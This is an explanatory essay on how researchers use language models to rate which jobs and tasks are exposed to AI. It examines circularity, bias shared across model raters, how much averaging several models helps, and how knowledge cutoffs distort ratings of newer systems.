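# When Language Models Rate Their Own Capabilities: Circularity and Bias in Measures of Job Exposure to AI

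## How language models came to rate their own reach

An AI exposure score estimates how much of the work in a job an AI system could speed up. Economists and governments use these scores to study which workers the technology may affect. Since 2023, many of the scores have come from large language models themselves, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A researcher gives the model a one-line description of a work task and a set of rules, and the model returns a rating. For example, given the task "Authorize drug refills and provide prescription information to pharmacies," the model rates whether a worker with access to a language model could do it just as well in half the time or less.

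The line comes from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. Release 27.2, which the best-known study used, lists 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations. Exposure is the degree to which access to a language model could substantially cut the time a task takes at equal quality. It does not mean that a job will disappear. The exposure score is the same whether an assistant who clears refill requests twice as fast ends up clearing twice as many, moving on to other duties, or losing the job.

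Researchers average the scores of a job's tasks to get a score for the job. Suppose a job has two core tasks, with scores of 1 and 0.5, and one task that O*NET marks as supplemental, with a score of 0. If core tasks count double, the weights are 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5, and the job scores 0.4 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.6. Weights vary between studies, but if a rater scores most tasks too high, the job's score will be too high under any of them.

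### One rubric for people and for GPT-4

Most of this work follows the template that Eloundou, Manning and two colleagues set in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). Three of the four worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The team wrote a rubric for rating tasks and gave it, with small differences in wording, to human annotators and to an early version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. A task is directly exposed if a worker using a language model through a chat window could finish it in half the time or less at equal quality. It is exposed through software if the model alone would not save that much time but a program built on top of it could. All other tasks are unexposed. The team reports three totals: alpha counts only direct exposure, beta adds exposure through software at half weight, and zeta adds it at full weight. The drug-refill task got the full mark of 1.

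For the human ratings, the four researchers labeled the plainly physical activities themselves and left most of the rest to contractors who had already reviewed the output of GPT models for OpenAI. These raters knew the technology well but the jobs less well. Eloundou and colleagues concede that the group was not occupationally diverse and could misjudge how reliable a model would be in unfamiliar work.

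Eloundou and colleagues adjusted GPT-4's prompt to bring its answers closer to a sample of their own labels, then had it rate every pairing of task and occupation. The adjustment was reasonable, since GPT-4's ratings shifted with the order, detail and wording of the instructions, and they had to choose some version. But it makes agreement between GPT-4 and the humans weak evidence that either is right. They treat neither set of ratings as ground truth and present the human ratings as their main result.

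The agreement figures also need to be compared with chance. On direct exposure, GPT-4 and the humans agreed about 80.8% of the time, but random labeling would have produced roughly 75% agreement because both rarely used that label. The humans gave it to about 15% of tasks and GPT-4 to about 14%, and the correlation between their ratings was 0.22. Agreement was far more informative on the zeta measure, which also counts exposure through software. There they agreed 82.1% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance, and the correlation was 0.65.

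GPT-4's average ratings were also higher than the humans' when they included software that could be built around a language model, but nearly the same for direct exposure, which counts the model alone. With software at full weight, the humans rated 47% of tasks as exposed and GPT-4 rated 56% as exposed. GPT-4 labeled 86 occupations as fully exposed, while the humans labeled 15. These differences don't show which raters were right.

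The headline estimate depends heavily on whether it includes software built on the models. The version of *GPTs are GPTs* that *Science* published in 2024 estimates that 1.8% of jobs could have over half their tasks affected by language models with simple interfaces. Adding current and likely future software raises the share to just over 46%.

### Whose abilities the score describes

Every exposure score has a rater, the person or model that assigns it, and a target system, the AI system whose abilities it should describe. When a language model assigns a score about language models, including itself, that score is a self-rating. The term covers several arrangements that people often confuse, and an error means something different in each.

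In the simplest setup, a model rates how well it could do a task, and someone could check the rating by giving the same model the task. *Towards the Terminator Economy* (Colombo, Mercorio and colleagues, 2024), a Catholic University of Milan working paper on a new exposure index, describes a method in which "LLMs assess their ability" to perform each of some 19,000 tasks. It presents this as an advantage over expert opinion or patent data. Anyone can rerun the procedure, and when better models arrive, their ratings should show how much they have improved.

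The Milan team asked more broadly how well AI could do each of 19,281 tasks, whether that AI was a language model, a system that processes images or a robot. Three small open models, Mistral, OpenChat and Orca Mini, each with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), rated the tasks from 1 for poor to 5 for excellent. The researchers gave each task the score that at least two models chose, or the lowest score if all three differed. They then weighted the tasks by relevance, importance and frequency to get a score for each job.

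So a text model was rating robots. For a taxi driver's task of completing accident reports, the three models gave 3, 2 and 3, and Mistral's explanation described image systems studying the crash scene while a language model helped to write the report. For vacuuming and washing cars, Mistral's explanation described robots as well suited to the work because they could physically do it, and Mistral then rated the task 1. That rating is not a report of the model's own ability. The same problem makes it hard to track progress with these scores, since a newer model may give higher ones because it can do more or because it rates robots more highly.

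For Eloundou and colleagues, GPT-4 rated a class of models like itself. The prompt told it to consider "the most powerful OpenAI large language model", able to take in 2,000 words of context but without information from the past year. At the time of labeling, the models available to the public belonged to the older GPT-3.5 family, and the researchers say their rubric should refer to models of that kind. They also say that what they had seen of GPT-4 strongly motivated the work. The rater is therefore easy to confuse with the target, as happens in *AI Exposure Scores*, a review by Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) from the research arm of the AI company Cohere, which describes the scores as answering whether GPT-4 can perform economically valuable tasks.

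In other cases, a newer model rates the capabilities of older ones. A 2026 labor market report by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the Eloundou scores to measure what language models could theoretically do. It notes that the scores reflect the abilities of early 2023 and could be updated. The obvious way to update them is to have a new model apply the old rubric. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) did this with three frontier models in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* and got average exposures that differed 3.6-fold.

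Even if the new models had agreed, their ratings alone would not show which AI system they described. A model that applies the 2,000-word limit is rating a system from 2023, while one that goes by "the most powerful" may be rating a current one. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski and Lee (2025) reduce this ambiguity by describing the AI to be rated each time. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimate what percentage of each O*NET task AI could perform at five stages: machine learning before ChatGPT, early language models, models that also handle images and video, models that reason step by step, and agents that carry out whole workflows with little oversight. For customer service representatives, the estimate was around 50% for early language models and above 80% for reasoning models. The raters stayed the same, so the rise comes entirely from the change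 in description. However, the raters may simply have inferred from the descriptions that each stage should score higher than the last.

The later stages of that list already overlap with the remaining arrangement, in which the model rates a future system. A clear example is the Inter-American Development Bank's index, which Benítez-Rueda and Parrado (2024) built in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* from what they call synthetic AI surveys. They gave GPT-4o the name of an occupation and its list of tasks and asked how likely AI was to replace it within one, five and ten years. They repeated the survey 100 times in fresh sessions, varying the setting that controls how random the model's answers are, and took the mean. Average exposure was 0.28 for one year, 0.38 for five and 0.44 for ten.

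Those answers varied very little from run to run, but they concerned systems that nobody had built and that GPT-4o's training text could not have described. They also concerned replacement, which is a different quantity from time saved. When asked to explain its five-year ratings, GPT-4o attributed the 0.2 for judges partly to the ethical weight of judging, and it cited regulation and cost for other jobs. When Benítez-Rueda and Parrado told it to ignore ethical, regulatory and social obstacles, the five-year average rose from 0.38 to 0.42. A low number in this index can therefore reflect either a low estimate of what AI can do or an expectation that society will refuse it. The two economists describe the 0.28 in one place as the likelihood of "potentially being impacted" and elsewhere as the likelihood of replacement, so it is hard to say what events would prove it wrong.

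Benítez-Rueda and Parrado tested the method against an earlier index by the researchers Felten, Raj and Seamans, which used online gig workers' opinions about which human abilities AI applications relate to. They replaced those opinions with GPT-4o's and reproduced the index with a correlation of 0.99. Both versions combine the opinions with the same O*NET data on how much each job needs each ability, which raises the correlation. More importantly, the test shows only that GPT-4o can stand in for gig workers giving their views on AI, not that the workers were right.

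### Who relies on the scores, and what would make them wrong

Lund and colleagues trace the Eloundou scores through work by universities, AI companies and governments. Researchers used the scores to choose which occupations to follow in a Danish study of chatbot adoption, and as one of four measures in a UK analysis of employment, wages and hours. Equitable Growth, a US economic research group, writes in its column *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* that policymakers, businesses and the media increasingly use exposure scores to make decisions. According to the column, the assumptions behind some scores include that a chatbot can accurately assess its own capabilities.

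Workers who read that their occupation is "highly exposed" may conclude that their jobs are in danger, and a policymaker may use the same estimate to decide where to spend scarce training money, as IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026) points out. Michelle Yin, one of the economists who reran the Eloundou rubric, would not change jobs or steer a child's choice of college major based on a single measure, according to Northwestern's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*.

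A rating overstates exposure if it marks a task as exposed when the target system could not halve the time the task takes at equal quality, and understates it if it marks the task as unexposed when the system could. The standard is what the system could do, whether or not people use it that way. Anthropic, for example, had not observed Claude handling drug refills but still judged the task's rating as fully exposed to be correct, because laws, missing software or the need for human checks can hold back a use that is technically possible.

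Whether an "AI exposure" score is too high also depends on which model it is meant to describe. Lund and colleagues estimate that frontier models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines performance on many tests, have risen about 26% since the original ratings. The index does not translate directly into hours saved at work, but the same 2023 exposure score could overstate what GPT-3.5 could do and understate what a 2026 model can do.

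### Ranking well and still getting the level wrong

A set of ratings has to get both the level (how much work counts as exposed) and the ranking (which tasks or jobs are rated more exposed than others) right. The tools for distinguishing the two come from the study of forecasts, and they are easiest to understand when a model predicts whether it will succeed at a task.

Two raters might estimate a model's chances on ten tasks, of which it will succeed at four. The generous rater gives each of those four tasks a 90% chance of success and each of the other six a 70% chance. The flat rater gives all ten a 40% chance.

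| Rater | Chance given to the 4 successes | Chance given to the 6 failures | Average prediction | Actual success rate | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 90% | 70% | 78% | 40% | 38 points | 1.0 |
| Flat | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.5 |

Overconfidence is the average predicted success rate minus the average actual success rate, when that is positive. The generous rater predicts 78% and the actual rate is 40%, so it is overconfident by 38 percentage points. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to tasks that will succeed than to tasks that will fail. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. The example has 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. The generous rater orders them all correctly and scores 1, the maximum. The flat rater ties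 on all of them and scores 0.5, as guessing would.

A rater is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 70% of the tasks it gives a 70% chance succeed. The generous rater gave six tasks a 70% chance and none succeeded, so it is very poorly calibrated. The flat rater gave ten tasks a 40% chance and four succeeded, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions don't help in choosing a task. You could repair the generous rater by trusting only its predictions above 80%, but you would need to know the outcomes to set that threshold.

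Most exposure ratings are labels or scores rather than probabilities of success, so these measures do not apply to them directly, but the distinction between level and ranking still does. The Milan team report that about a third of US employment is highly exposed to AI, but they divided the distribution of their scores into thirds and called the top third high. The three groups held 34%, 32% and 34% of employment. The figure mostly reflects where they set the cutoff, and it would have been much the same if the three models had rated every task a point higher.

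The development bank's index, by contrast, depends on the absolute level of the exposure scores. It multiplies average exposure by total employment to estimate that about 60 million US jobs are exposed over five years. Benítez-Rueda and Parrado also had GPT-4o rate each task separately, then averaged the results for each occupation. The ranking of occupations stayed close to the original, with a correlation of 0.89, but the five-year average rose from 0.38 to 0.56. Using 0.56 in the same calculation raises the estimate to roughly 85 million jobs.

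## Why the method is called circular, and which error averaging cannot remove

Benítez-Rueda and Parrado added about 25 million jobs to their estimate by changing how they put the question to the same rater. Average exposure changed far more when Yin, Vu and Persico put one question to different raters. Yin and colleagues don't think a better choice of model would solve the problem, and they call the whole approach circular. In a passage that Northwestern quotes, they write that "the technology being studied serves as the instrument that measures its own reach."

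The word "circular" covers three separate claims about the method: that the instrument changes whenever the technology does, that all the raters share beliefs that may be wrong, and that published scores and observed use feed back into later raters. Having a model rate its own abilities doesn't quite assume the conclusion, as a circular argument does. Many instruments are affected by the thing they measure, and they can still be accurate if they are calibrated. The glass of a mercury thermometer expands in the heat along with the mercury, but the reading is still right because the maker marked the scale against known temperatures.

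### Three claims in one charge

Yin and colleagues object most directly to updating old scores with new models. When a researcher has a newly released model apply the 2023 rubric, both the technology being rated and the model rating it have changed. Suppose the true exposure of a task rises from 0.30 to 0.40. If the old model's rating was correct and the new model's is 0.15 too low, the score falls from 0.30 to 0.25, and AI seems to have become worse at the task. Researchers could correct for this if they could check the ratings independently, for instance by timing workers on a few hundred tasks with and without each model to estimate how far each model's ratings are too high or too low.

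Shared beliefs are harder to notice. *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025), a study of British jobs since updated with models and data from 2026, points out that the training text of language models probably includes the academic and policy writing that first defined AI exposure. The models' ratings may then partly repeat what people already believe about the technology. If every model was trained on text saying that AI is about to transform paralegal work, every model may rate paralegal tasks highly whether or not it can do them. An independent check would reveal this error too, but comparing the raters with one another would not, because it shows only where they differ.

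The feedback claim concerns what happens after publication. Lund and colleagues call the 2023 scores an empirical foundation of the debate on the future of work, and note that people who use them do not always repeat the limits stated in the original paper. The scores have now reached official statistics. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) groups US occupations by exposure using five data sources, some of which rely on classifications by language models. The bureau warns that such classifications depend on the model and prompt, and that its theoretical sources describe AI as of mid-2023 or earlier. A model trained next year may well have these categories in its training data and repeat them.

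Feedback does not always introduce error into the ratings. Training text about accountants using chatbots to draft letters, for example, gives a model accurate information about what chatbots can do. Henseke and colleagues checked whether ratings drifted toward the tasks people already use AI for, and found clear drift in only one of six pairs of model generations.

More seriously, feedback can affect the checks as well as the ratings. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, describe a measure by Massenkoff and McCrory that multiplies the Eloundou ratings by each occupation's share of conversations with Claude. Anyone who tests new ratings against that measure is partly testing them against old ratings. Worker surveys can fail in a similar way. Henseke and colleagues give an example in which public talk about AI-assisted problem solving could raise a model's rating of that activity and also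 make workers more likely to call their problem-solving software "AI." The ratings and the survey would then agree for a reason unrelated to what the software can do. A changing instrument and a shared belief are both harmless where a truly independent check exists, but feedback makes such checks harder to find.

Equitable Growth calls exposure scores conjecture rather than measurement, and says nobody can know whether current scores are correct because there is no evidence yet to compare them with. In a position paper, *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) argue that researchers should stop relying on a model's priors alone, meaning the assumptions built into it that it falls back on when given only a task description.

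Records of what people ask chatbots are the obvious source of that evidence, but the people in them are not representative of the workforce. Computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of US employment but 32% of consumer conversations with Claude, according to Yin and Ogut. Food preparation workers make up 8.8% of employment and 0.7% of conversations. When Yin and Ogut reweighted the records to match the workforce, the estimated link between exposure and employment shrank by 93% for a measure based on Claude conversations and by 42% for one based on Microsoft's Copilot.

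### One rubric, four raters

In their replication, Yin and colleagues gave the Eloundou rubric and the O*NET tasks to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, and compared the results with the original GPT-4 scores. Mean exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 across models. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026), citing the full working paper, reports that pairs of models gave the same label to 57–73% of tasks.

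Yin has described the range of 14% to 51% in two ways. She told Northwestern that it was the share of the average job's tasks that could be affected, but her article for IZA World of Labor gives it as the share of occupations with "high direct exposure." The first description must be right, because the working paper's abstract reports a 3.6-fold gap in mean exposure, and 0.51 divided by 0.14 is 3.6. The share of occupations that count as highly exposed varied far more, from 3% under one model to 51% under another.

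A count of jobs above a cutoff usually changes more than the average does when scores shift. Suppose most occupations score between 0.40 and 0.50 and the cutoff is 0.50. If a second rater scores every occupation 0.10 higher, the average rises by only 0.10, but the share of "highly exposed" jobs goes from almost none to almost all.

The models also ranked jobs differently, and Yin says the rankings "barely correlate with each other." Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower, and there were similar differences for advertising managers and chief executives.

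If all four models were rating the same AI system, at least one of their averages is off by 0.185 or more, which is half the gap between 0.14 and 0.51. That is a large error on a scale from 0 to 1. But the models may have been rating different systems, since the rubric doesn't specify one, and the spread doesn't show which averages are wrong.

The replication is strong evidence that raters differ, but it does not show that the method is circular, because a mistaken belief shared by all four models would not have appeared in its results. If the models had agreed on every task, the worry about shared beliefs would have been just as serious, though probably fewer people would have raised it.

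Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink asked language models a different question, namely how feasible it would be to train an AI system on each O*NET task by reinforcement learning, in which a system practices a task and receives rewards for success. Three models rated nearly 18,000 tasks, and their scores agreed almost perfectly at the level of occupations, with a correlation of about 0.97. Some of that agreement was easy to reach because models rarely disagree about whether a task is physical. The rubric gives a zero to any task that needs a body, and 44% of tasks do. Even so, the scores for individual tasks correlated at 0.87 to 0.90. Language models can clearly agree about work when the question is well suited to them, but their agreement does not show that they are right.

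### What averaging removes

Yin and colleagues recommend that studies report results from several models. It is tempting to go one step further and average them, in the hope that the errors will cancel. Henseke and colleagues wrote down an error model that shows how far this can work. A rating of a task by a given model is a sum:

rating = true exposure + shared error + rater-specific error + noise

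Shared error is common to every rater, while rater-specific error differs from one model to another. Noise is the rest, including the randomness that makes a model answer differently when the same prompt is run twice.

In a simple example without noise, a task has a true exposure of 0.40, and three models all overrate it by 0.10 because they learned from the same exaggerated articles. Each model also has its own error.

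| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True exposure | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Shared error | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Rater-specific error | +0.12 | −0.03 | −0.09 | 0 |
| Rating | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

Averaging removed the rater-specific errors, which cancel exactly here, but not the shared error. Model C alone came within 0.01 of the truth because its own underestimate happened to offset the shared overestimate. Averaging it with the others gave a less accurate estimate than Model C's alone.

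A researcher sees only the bottom row. The same three ratings would appear if the true exposure were 0.50 and there were no shared error, or if it were 0.60 and all three models underrated it by 0.10. Adding more models wouldn't help the researcher tell these cases apart, because any shared error would affect the new models too.

The example uses a single task, but with several tasks, shared error can also change their ranking if it differs between them. If every model adds 0.10 to every task's score, the scores are too high but the ranking is correct. Suppose instead that every model adds 0.20 to writing tasks and nothing to others. Every model then gives a writing task with a true exposure of 0.40 a score of 0.60, and wrongly ranks it above a scheduling task with a true exposure of 0.50.

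The effect of averaging also depends on what is averaged. Benítez-Rueda and Parrado repeated their survey of GPT-4o 100 times, which reduces only noise. *Large Language Models at Work in China's Labor Market* (2023) used three raters (GPT-4 and the Chinese models GLM and InternLM), each of which scored every occupation eight times. Averaging the eight runs reduces noise, and averaging across the three models would also reduce rater-specific error.

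Henseke and colleagues measured how much each kind of variation changes the ranking of tasks, using a reliability score on which 1 means that two ratings order the tasks identically. Rerunning the same prompt on the same model gave 0.96 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.89 for GPT-4o. Small changes to the prompt gave 0.85, switching between versions of Google's Gemini gave 0.75, and switching between companies gave 0.76. Giving nearly the same answer 100 times is therefore the easiest of these tests for a model to pass. A panel with one current model from each company would miss a good part of the disagreement, because a company's older and newer models can differ as much as models from different companies.

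*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), a study of when language models can stand in for human annotators, contains a formula for how much a larger panel helps. Let *k* be the number of raters, *B* their average bias, *V* the variance of each rater's remaining error, and *γ* the correlation between the remaining errors of any two raters. The expected squared error of the panel's average is then

*B*² + *γV* + (1 − *γ*)*V*/*k*

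Only the last term shrinks as the panel grows. Suppose the raters score 0.10 too high on average, their remaining errors have a standard deviation of 0.10 (so *V* is 0.01), and those errors correlate at 0.3. With one rater, the expected squared error is 0.010 + 0.003 + 0.007 = 0.020, a typical miss of 0.14. Nine raters reduce the typical miss to 0.117, and an unlimited number would reduce it only to 0.114, so most of the error remains however many raters are added.

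### Nine models rate British jobs

Henseke and colleagues ran this kind of panel on real data. They took 44 general work activities from the British Skills and Employment Surveys, such as writing long documents or carrying heavy objects, and paired each with 25 groups of occupations, giving 1,100 combinations. Nine models rated them: three versions of Gemini, five of GPT and the Chinese model GLM 5.2. For each combination, each model gave three probabilities: that a language model alone would save at least a quarter of the time, that it would do so only with added software or image processing, and that it would not do so in either case. The index counts the first probability in full and the second at half weight. To calculate exposure for jobs, the researchers weighted each activity by how important it was to the 5,784 workers surveyed in 2023–24, according to their own answers.

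The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending only on which model did the rating, and mean exposure ranged from 0.29 to 0.46. The rankings were much steadier: correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, with a median of 0.81, and all nine models ranked physical strength and stamina in the last two places. Henseke and colleagues therefore used only a worker's percentile rank in the rest of the study.

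That steadiness seems to conflict with Yin's remark that the models' rankings barely correlate. The rubric probably explains part of the gap. When Henseke and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro apply the original Eloundou rubric, the resulting ranking correlated with the same model's ranking under their own prompt at only 0.57, lower than for any two different models in the panel. The older rubric requires the rater to pick one of three categories, each with a single score. If a model rates "exposed" and "unexposed" as almost equally likely, a small difference in judgment can therefore produce a large difference in score. Asking for probabilities preserves that uncertainty. Having only three possible scores also creates many ties, which lower the correlation.

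### When the choice of rater changes an economic result

Economists mostly use exposure scores to estimate other things, so it matters whether disagreement between raters affects those estimates. Yin and colleagues tested this with a difference-in-differences design, which compares how employment changed over time for more and less exposed groups. In data on individuals, the size of the estimated effect varied 2.4-fold across raters. In data on counties, one rater's scores produced a statistically significant negative estimate, while another's produced a positive estimate that was not significant.

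Yin's IZA article describes the county result as employment losses under one model and employment gains under another. That is a little too strong, since the positive estimate isn't statistically significant and is therefore compatible with no effect. The change still matters to anyone who would have published the first result. If the scores enter the regression as plain numbers, the sign can't change just because one model gives higher scores overall. Adding 0.10 to every county's score leaves the slope unchanged, and doubling every score halves the slope without reversing it. For the sign to change, the models' scores must differ on which counties are more exposed, or by how much.

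Henseke and colleagues ran each of their own analyses nine times, once per rater. The choice of rater hardly affected one result but almost entirely determined another.

The robust result is that hourly pay in occupations around the 81st percentile of exposure has fallen by about 2% since 2022 relative to pay in occupations around the 29th. The estimates based on the nine models' ratings ranged from 1.8% to 2.2%, and all were statistically significant, so a researcher using any one of the models would have reported much the same result. The choice of rater accounted for only about a twentieth of the uncertainty. However, the pay gap had been narrowing since before ChatGPT, so this doesn't show an effect of AI.

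After 2022, new job postings fell in more exposed occupations relative to others, whichever of the nine raters' scores were used. When the researchers allowed for the possibility that jobs that can be done from home could have followed their own trend, seven raters produced significant positive estimates. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o produced small negative ones, and the combined estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Differences between raters accounted for 98% of the remaining uncertainty.

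Exposure and remote work are highly correlated across occupations (0.82). Controlling for remote work therefore removes most of the variation that the nine raters agree on, and the estimate depends on where they differ. A study with a single rater could have reported a precise positive association or none at all. Its margin of error would have accounted for sampling error but not for the choice of model.

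Rerunning an analysis with several raters is an easy way to catch this problem, and there is little reason to skip it. The pay estimates matched across all nine raters, but they would also have matched if the raters had all made the same mistakes about which jobs are exposed.

### A reliability of 0.96

The same limit applies to the study's most impressive figure. Henseke and colleagues put the reliability of a single rating at 0.75 and that of the nine-model average at 0.96, which could easily be misread as 96% accuracy.

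The reliability figure comes from splitting the variance of the ratings into two parts. Differences between combinations of activity and occupation, regardless of who does the rating, account for 0.0376. Differences between raters account for 0.0125, of which 72% is specific to how a particular model rates a particular combination, 17% comes from model versions and 11% from companies. Reliability is the first part divided by the total, so for a single rater it is 0.0376 / (0.0376 + 0.0125) = 0.75. Averaging nine raters divides the rater part by nine, to about 0.0014, which raises reliability to 0.0376 / (0.0376 + 0.0014) = 0.96.

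The calculation treats the nine raters as interchangeable, which is only roughly true. A bigger problem is that the 0.0376 includes everything the raters agree on, both true exposure and shared error. Suppose half of it were shared error, unrelated to how exposed the work really is. The reliability of the average would still be 0.96, because nothing in the formula would change, but the average would correlate with true exposure at only about 0.69. If all of it were shared error, the reliability would still be 0.96, but the ratings would be worthless as a measure of exposure. Henseke and colleagues say that their figure describes how well the panel deals with rater-specific error and noise, and that the panel cannot be used to work out whether a shared error exists or how large it is.

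*JABER* (2026), a method for quality control of labels produced by people and models, includes the same ambiguity in its calculations. Model judges may agree because the label is correct or because they share a bias, and the method updates the probability of both explanations as new judgments come in.

### Shared mistakes where the answers are known

None of this proves that the shared error in exposure ratings is large, and it could be zero. The best reason to think it isn't zero comes from areas where researchers know the right answers and can count how often models make the same mistake.

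*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, using 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so random guessing would have produced a match a third of the time. The models matched 60% of the time. On a second set of questions, most of them with ten options, 349 models matched 42% of the time, against 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

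More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Better models may therefore not fix the problem. They make fewer mistakes, but they tend to make the same ones, so a panel of the best models provides less independent evidence than its size suggests.

Majority voting doesn't remove errors that models share either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the models had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, including most of those the vote got wrong.

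Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions and compared the ratings with human ones. This task is closer than a legal exam to rating exposure, which is also a judgment against a rubric. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the gaps between model and human ratings correlated at about 0.65. That figure likely overstates the models' shared error, because a human rater's mistake shows up in every model's gap. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that judges from different vendors disagreed with human labels in the same places. Those models tended to score below the humans, so shared errors need not be overestimates. Possible causes include reading the rubric too literally, a tendency to avoid top scores and common beliefs from training, but the study's data could not separate them.

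These results should change how researchers choose raters. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) had three models score 114 work tasks. Scores from Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet correlated at 0.77 with each other, but at 0.41 and 0.31 respectively with scores from a small GPT-4o model. The paper concludes that models from one family are the better choice for a statistical method that uses two noisy measures to correct each other. But that method requires the two measures to have independent errors, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that models from the same company are the most likely to share errors. The higher correlation between the two Claude models may therefore be a reason not to pair them.

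### Human raters have heard the same story

Defenders of model ratings can answer that human raters are open to the same error. People read the same articles about AI that models are trained on, so if a widely repeated claim about the technology is wrong, it will bias their ratings in the same direction. The human raters in the Eloundou study also knew the technology better than the jobs they were rating.

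Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, provides evidence for this reply by comparing the Felten, Raj and Seamans index, built on gig workers' opinions, with the Eloundou scores. Both largely capture how much mental work a job involves. Rai found that an index built from patents did not have this problem, which suggests that the problem comes from relying on judgments, whether by people or by models. If so, both kinds of rater may be applying a simple rule that AI does mental work, which would produce respectable scores even if the raters knew little about what AI can do with a particular task.

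Henseke and colleagues compared their index, built from nine models, with both the GPT-4 and human versions of the Eloundou scores. If the nine models shared an error with GPT-4 that people don't make, the index should have agreed better with GPT-4's version. The correlations were 0.753 with GPT-4's version and 0.758 with the human one. This counts against an error that only language models make, but the evidence is weakened because the Eloundou team had tuned GPT-4's prompt toward their own labels. An error that models and people both make would also leave the two correlations this close.

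So the reply works as a defense against the charge that the models are worse than people, but it doesn't show that either is right. It also gives another reason not to treat agreement between GPT-4 and human annotators as an independent check. The formula in *From Fallback to Frontline* applies to panels of people as well as models. Under it, the better panel is the one with the smaller total error, but calculating that error requires knowing each panel's bias, which nobody has measured for exposure ratings.

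People who have used AI for a task have one advantage over a language model as raters. A pharmacist who has spent a month clearing refill requests with a chatbot knows something about that task that may not appear in any article. Researchers can recruit such pharmacists, but most human ratings of exposure have not come from people with that experience. A language model asked to rate a task from a one-line description has only its training to go on, which may contain very little about the newest systems.

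## Rating a system that the training text does not describe

A language model learns from text written before it existed. Its developer collects text up to some date, called the knowledge cutoff, then trains and tests the model and releases it months later. Journalists, researchers and users start to describe what the model can do only after its release. Anything the model learned about language models from its training text is therefore about earlier models. AI systems have mostly improved from year to year, so a model that relies on its training text to rate current systems will probably rate them too low.

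The delay varies a lot among the models that have rated jobs. GPT-4's training text came mainly from before September 2021, with traces of later material, according to OpenAI's report as summarized in *Dolma* (2024), a paper on training data. *LLM Generated Distribution-Based Prediction of US Electoral Results, Part I* (2024) gives a training cutoff of October 2023 for GPT-4o, *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists April 2024 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) reports September 2024 for GPT-5.

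| Rater | Training text ends | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | September 2021 (mostly) | March 2023 | 18 months |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | May 2024 | 7 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | June 2024 | 2 months |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | August 2025 | 11 months |

These dates are only a rough guide. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past its stated cutoff. That knowledge can also thin out well before the cutoff, because people keep writing about an event for years and the last months before a cutoff have had little coverage. Anthropic states a cutoff of January 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4. *LLMLagBench*, which dates a model's knowledge by testing it on past events, gives both February 2023 and December 2024.

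Models also tend to place their own training cutoff too early. Claude 3.5 Sonnet put its cutoff at September 2022, 19 months before the date Anthropic gives and two months before ChatGPT came out. If a prompt refers to "current" AI without defining it, such a model may describe the AI of 2022.

Developers can fill part of the gap after the main training run. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code generation, notes that the main training data for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra ends in September 2025, but its later training used data up to May 2026. Chat apps can also add recent facts in hidden instructions. Researchers who send thousands of tasks through a programming interface normally write their own instructions, so the model doing the rating may get none of those facts.

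### What GPT-4 needed from its rubric

Most of GPT-4's training text dates from before September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. OpenAI's strongest publicly known general language model at that point was GPT-3, from 2020. GPT-3.5 came later, and GPT-4 far outperformed GPT-3.5 on many tests. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) places GPT-4 around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam and GPT-3.5 in the bottom 10%. On AP Calculus, GPT-4 scored 4 out of 5 and GPT-3.5 scored 1.

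GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did equally well on other tests, both scoring 2 out of 5 on AP English Language and 4 out of 6 on the writing part of the GRE, an exam for graduate school. A rater that assumed GPT-4 was no better than GPT-3.5 would have been badly wrong about legal questions but about right on exam essays. So a rater with outdated information about AI can rank tasks in the wrong order as well as rate them too low. Other models with a similar training cutoff would probably share some of these errors.

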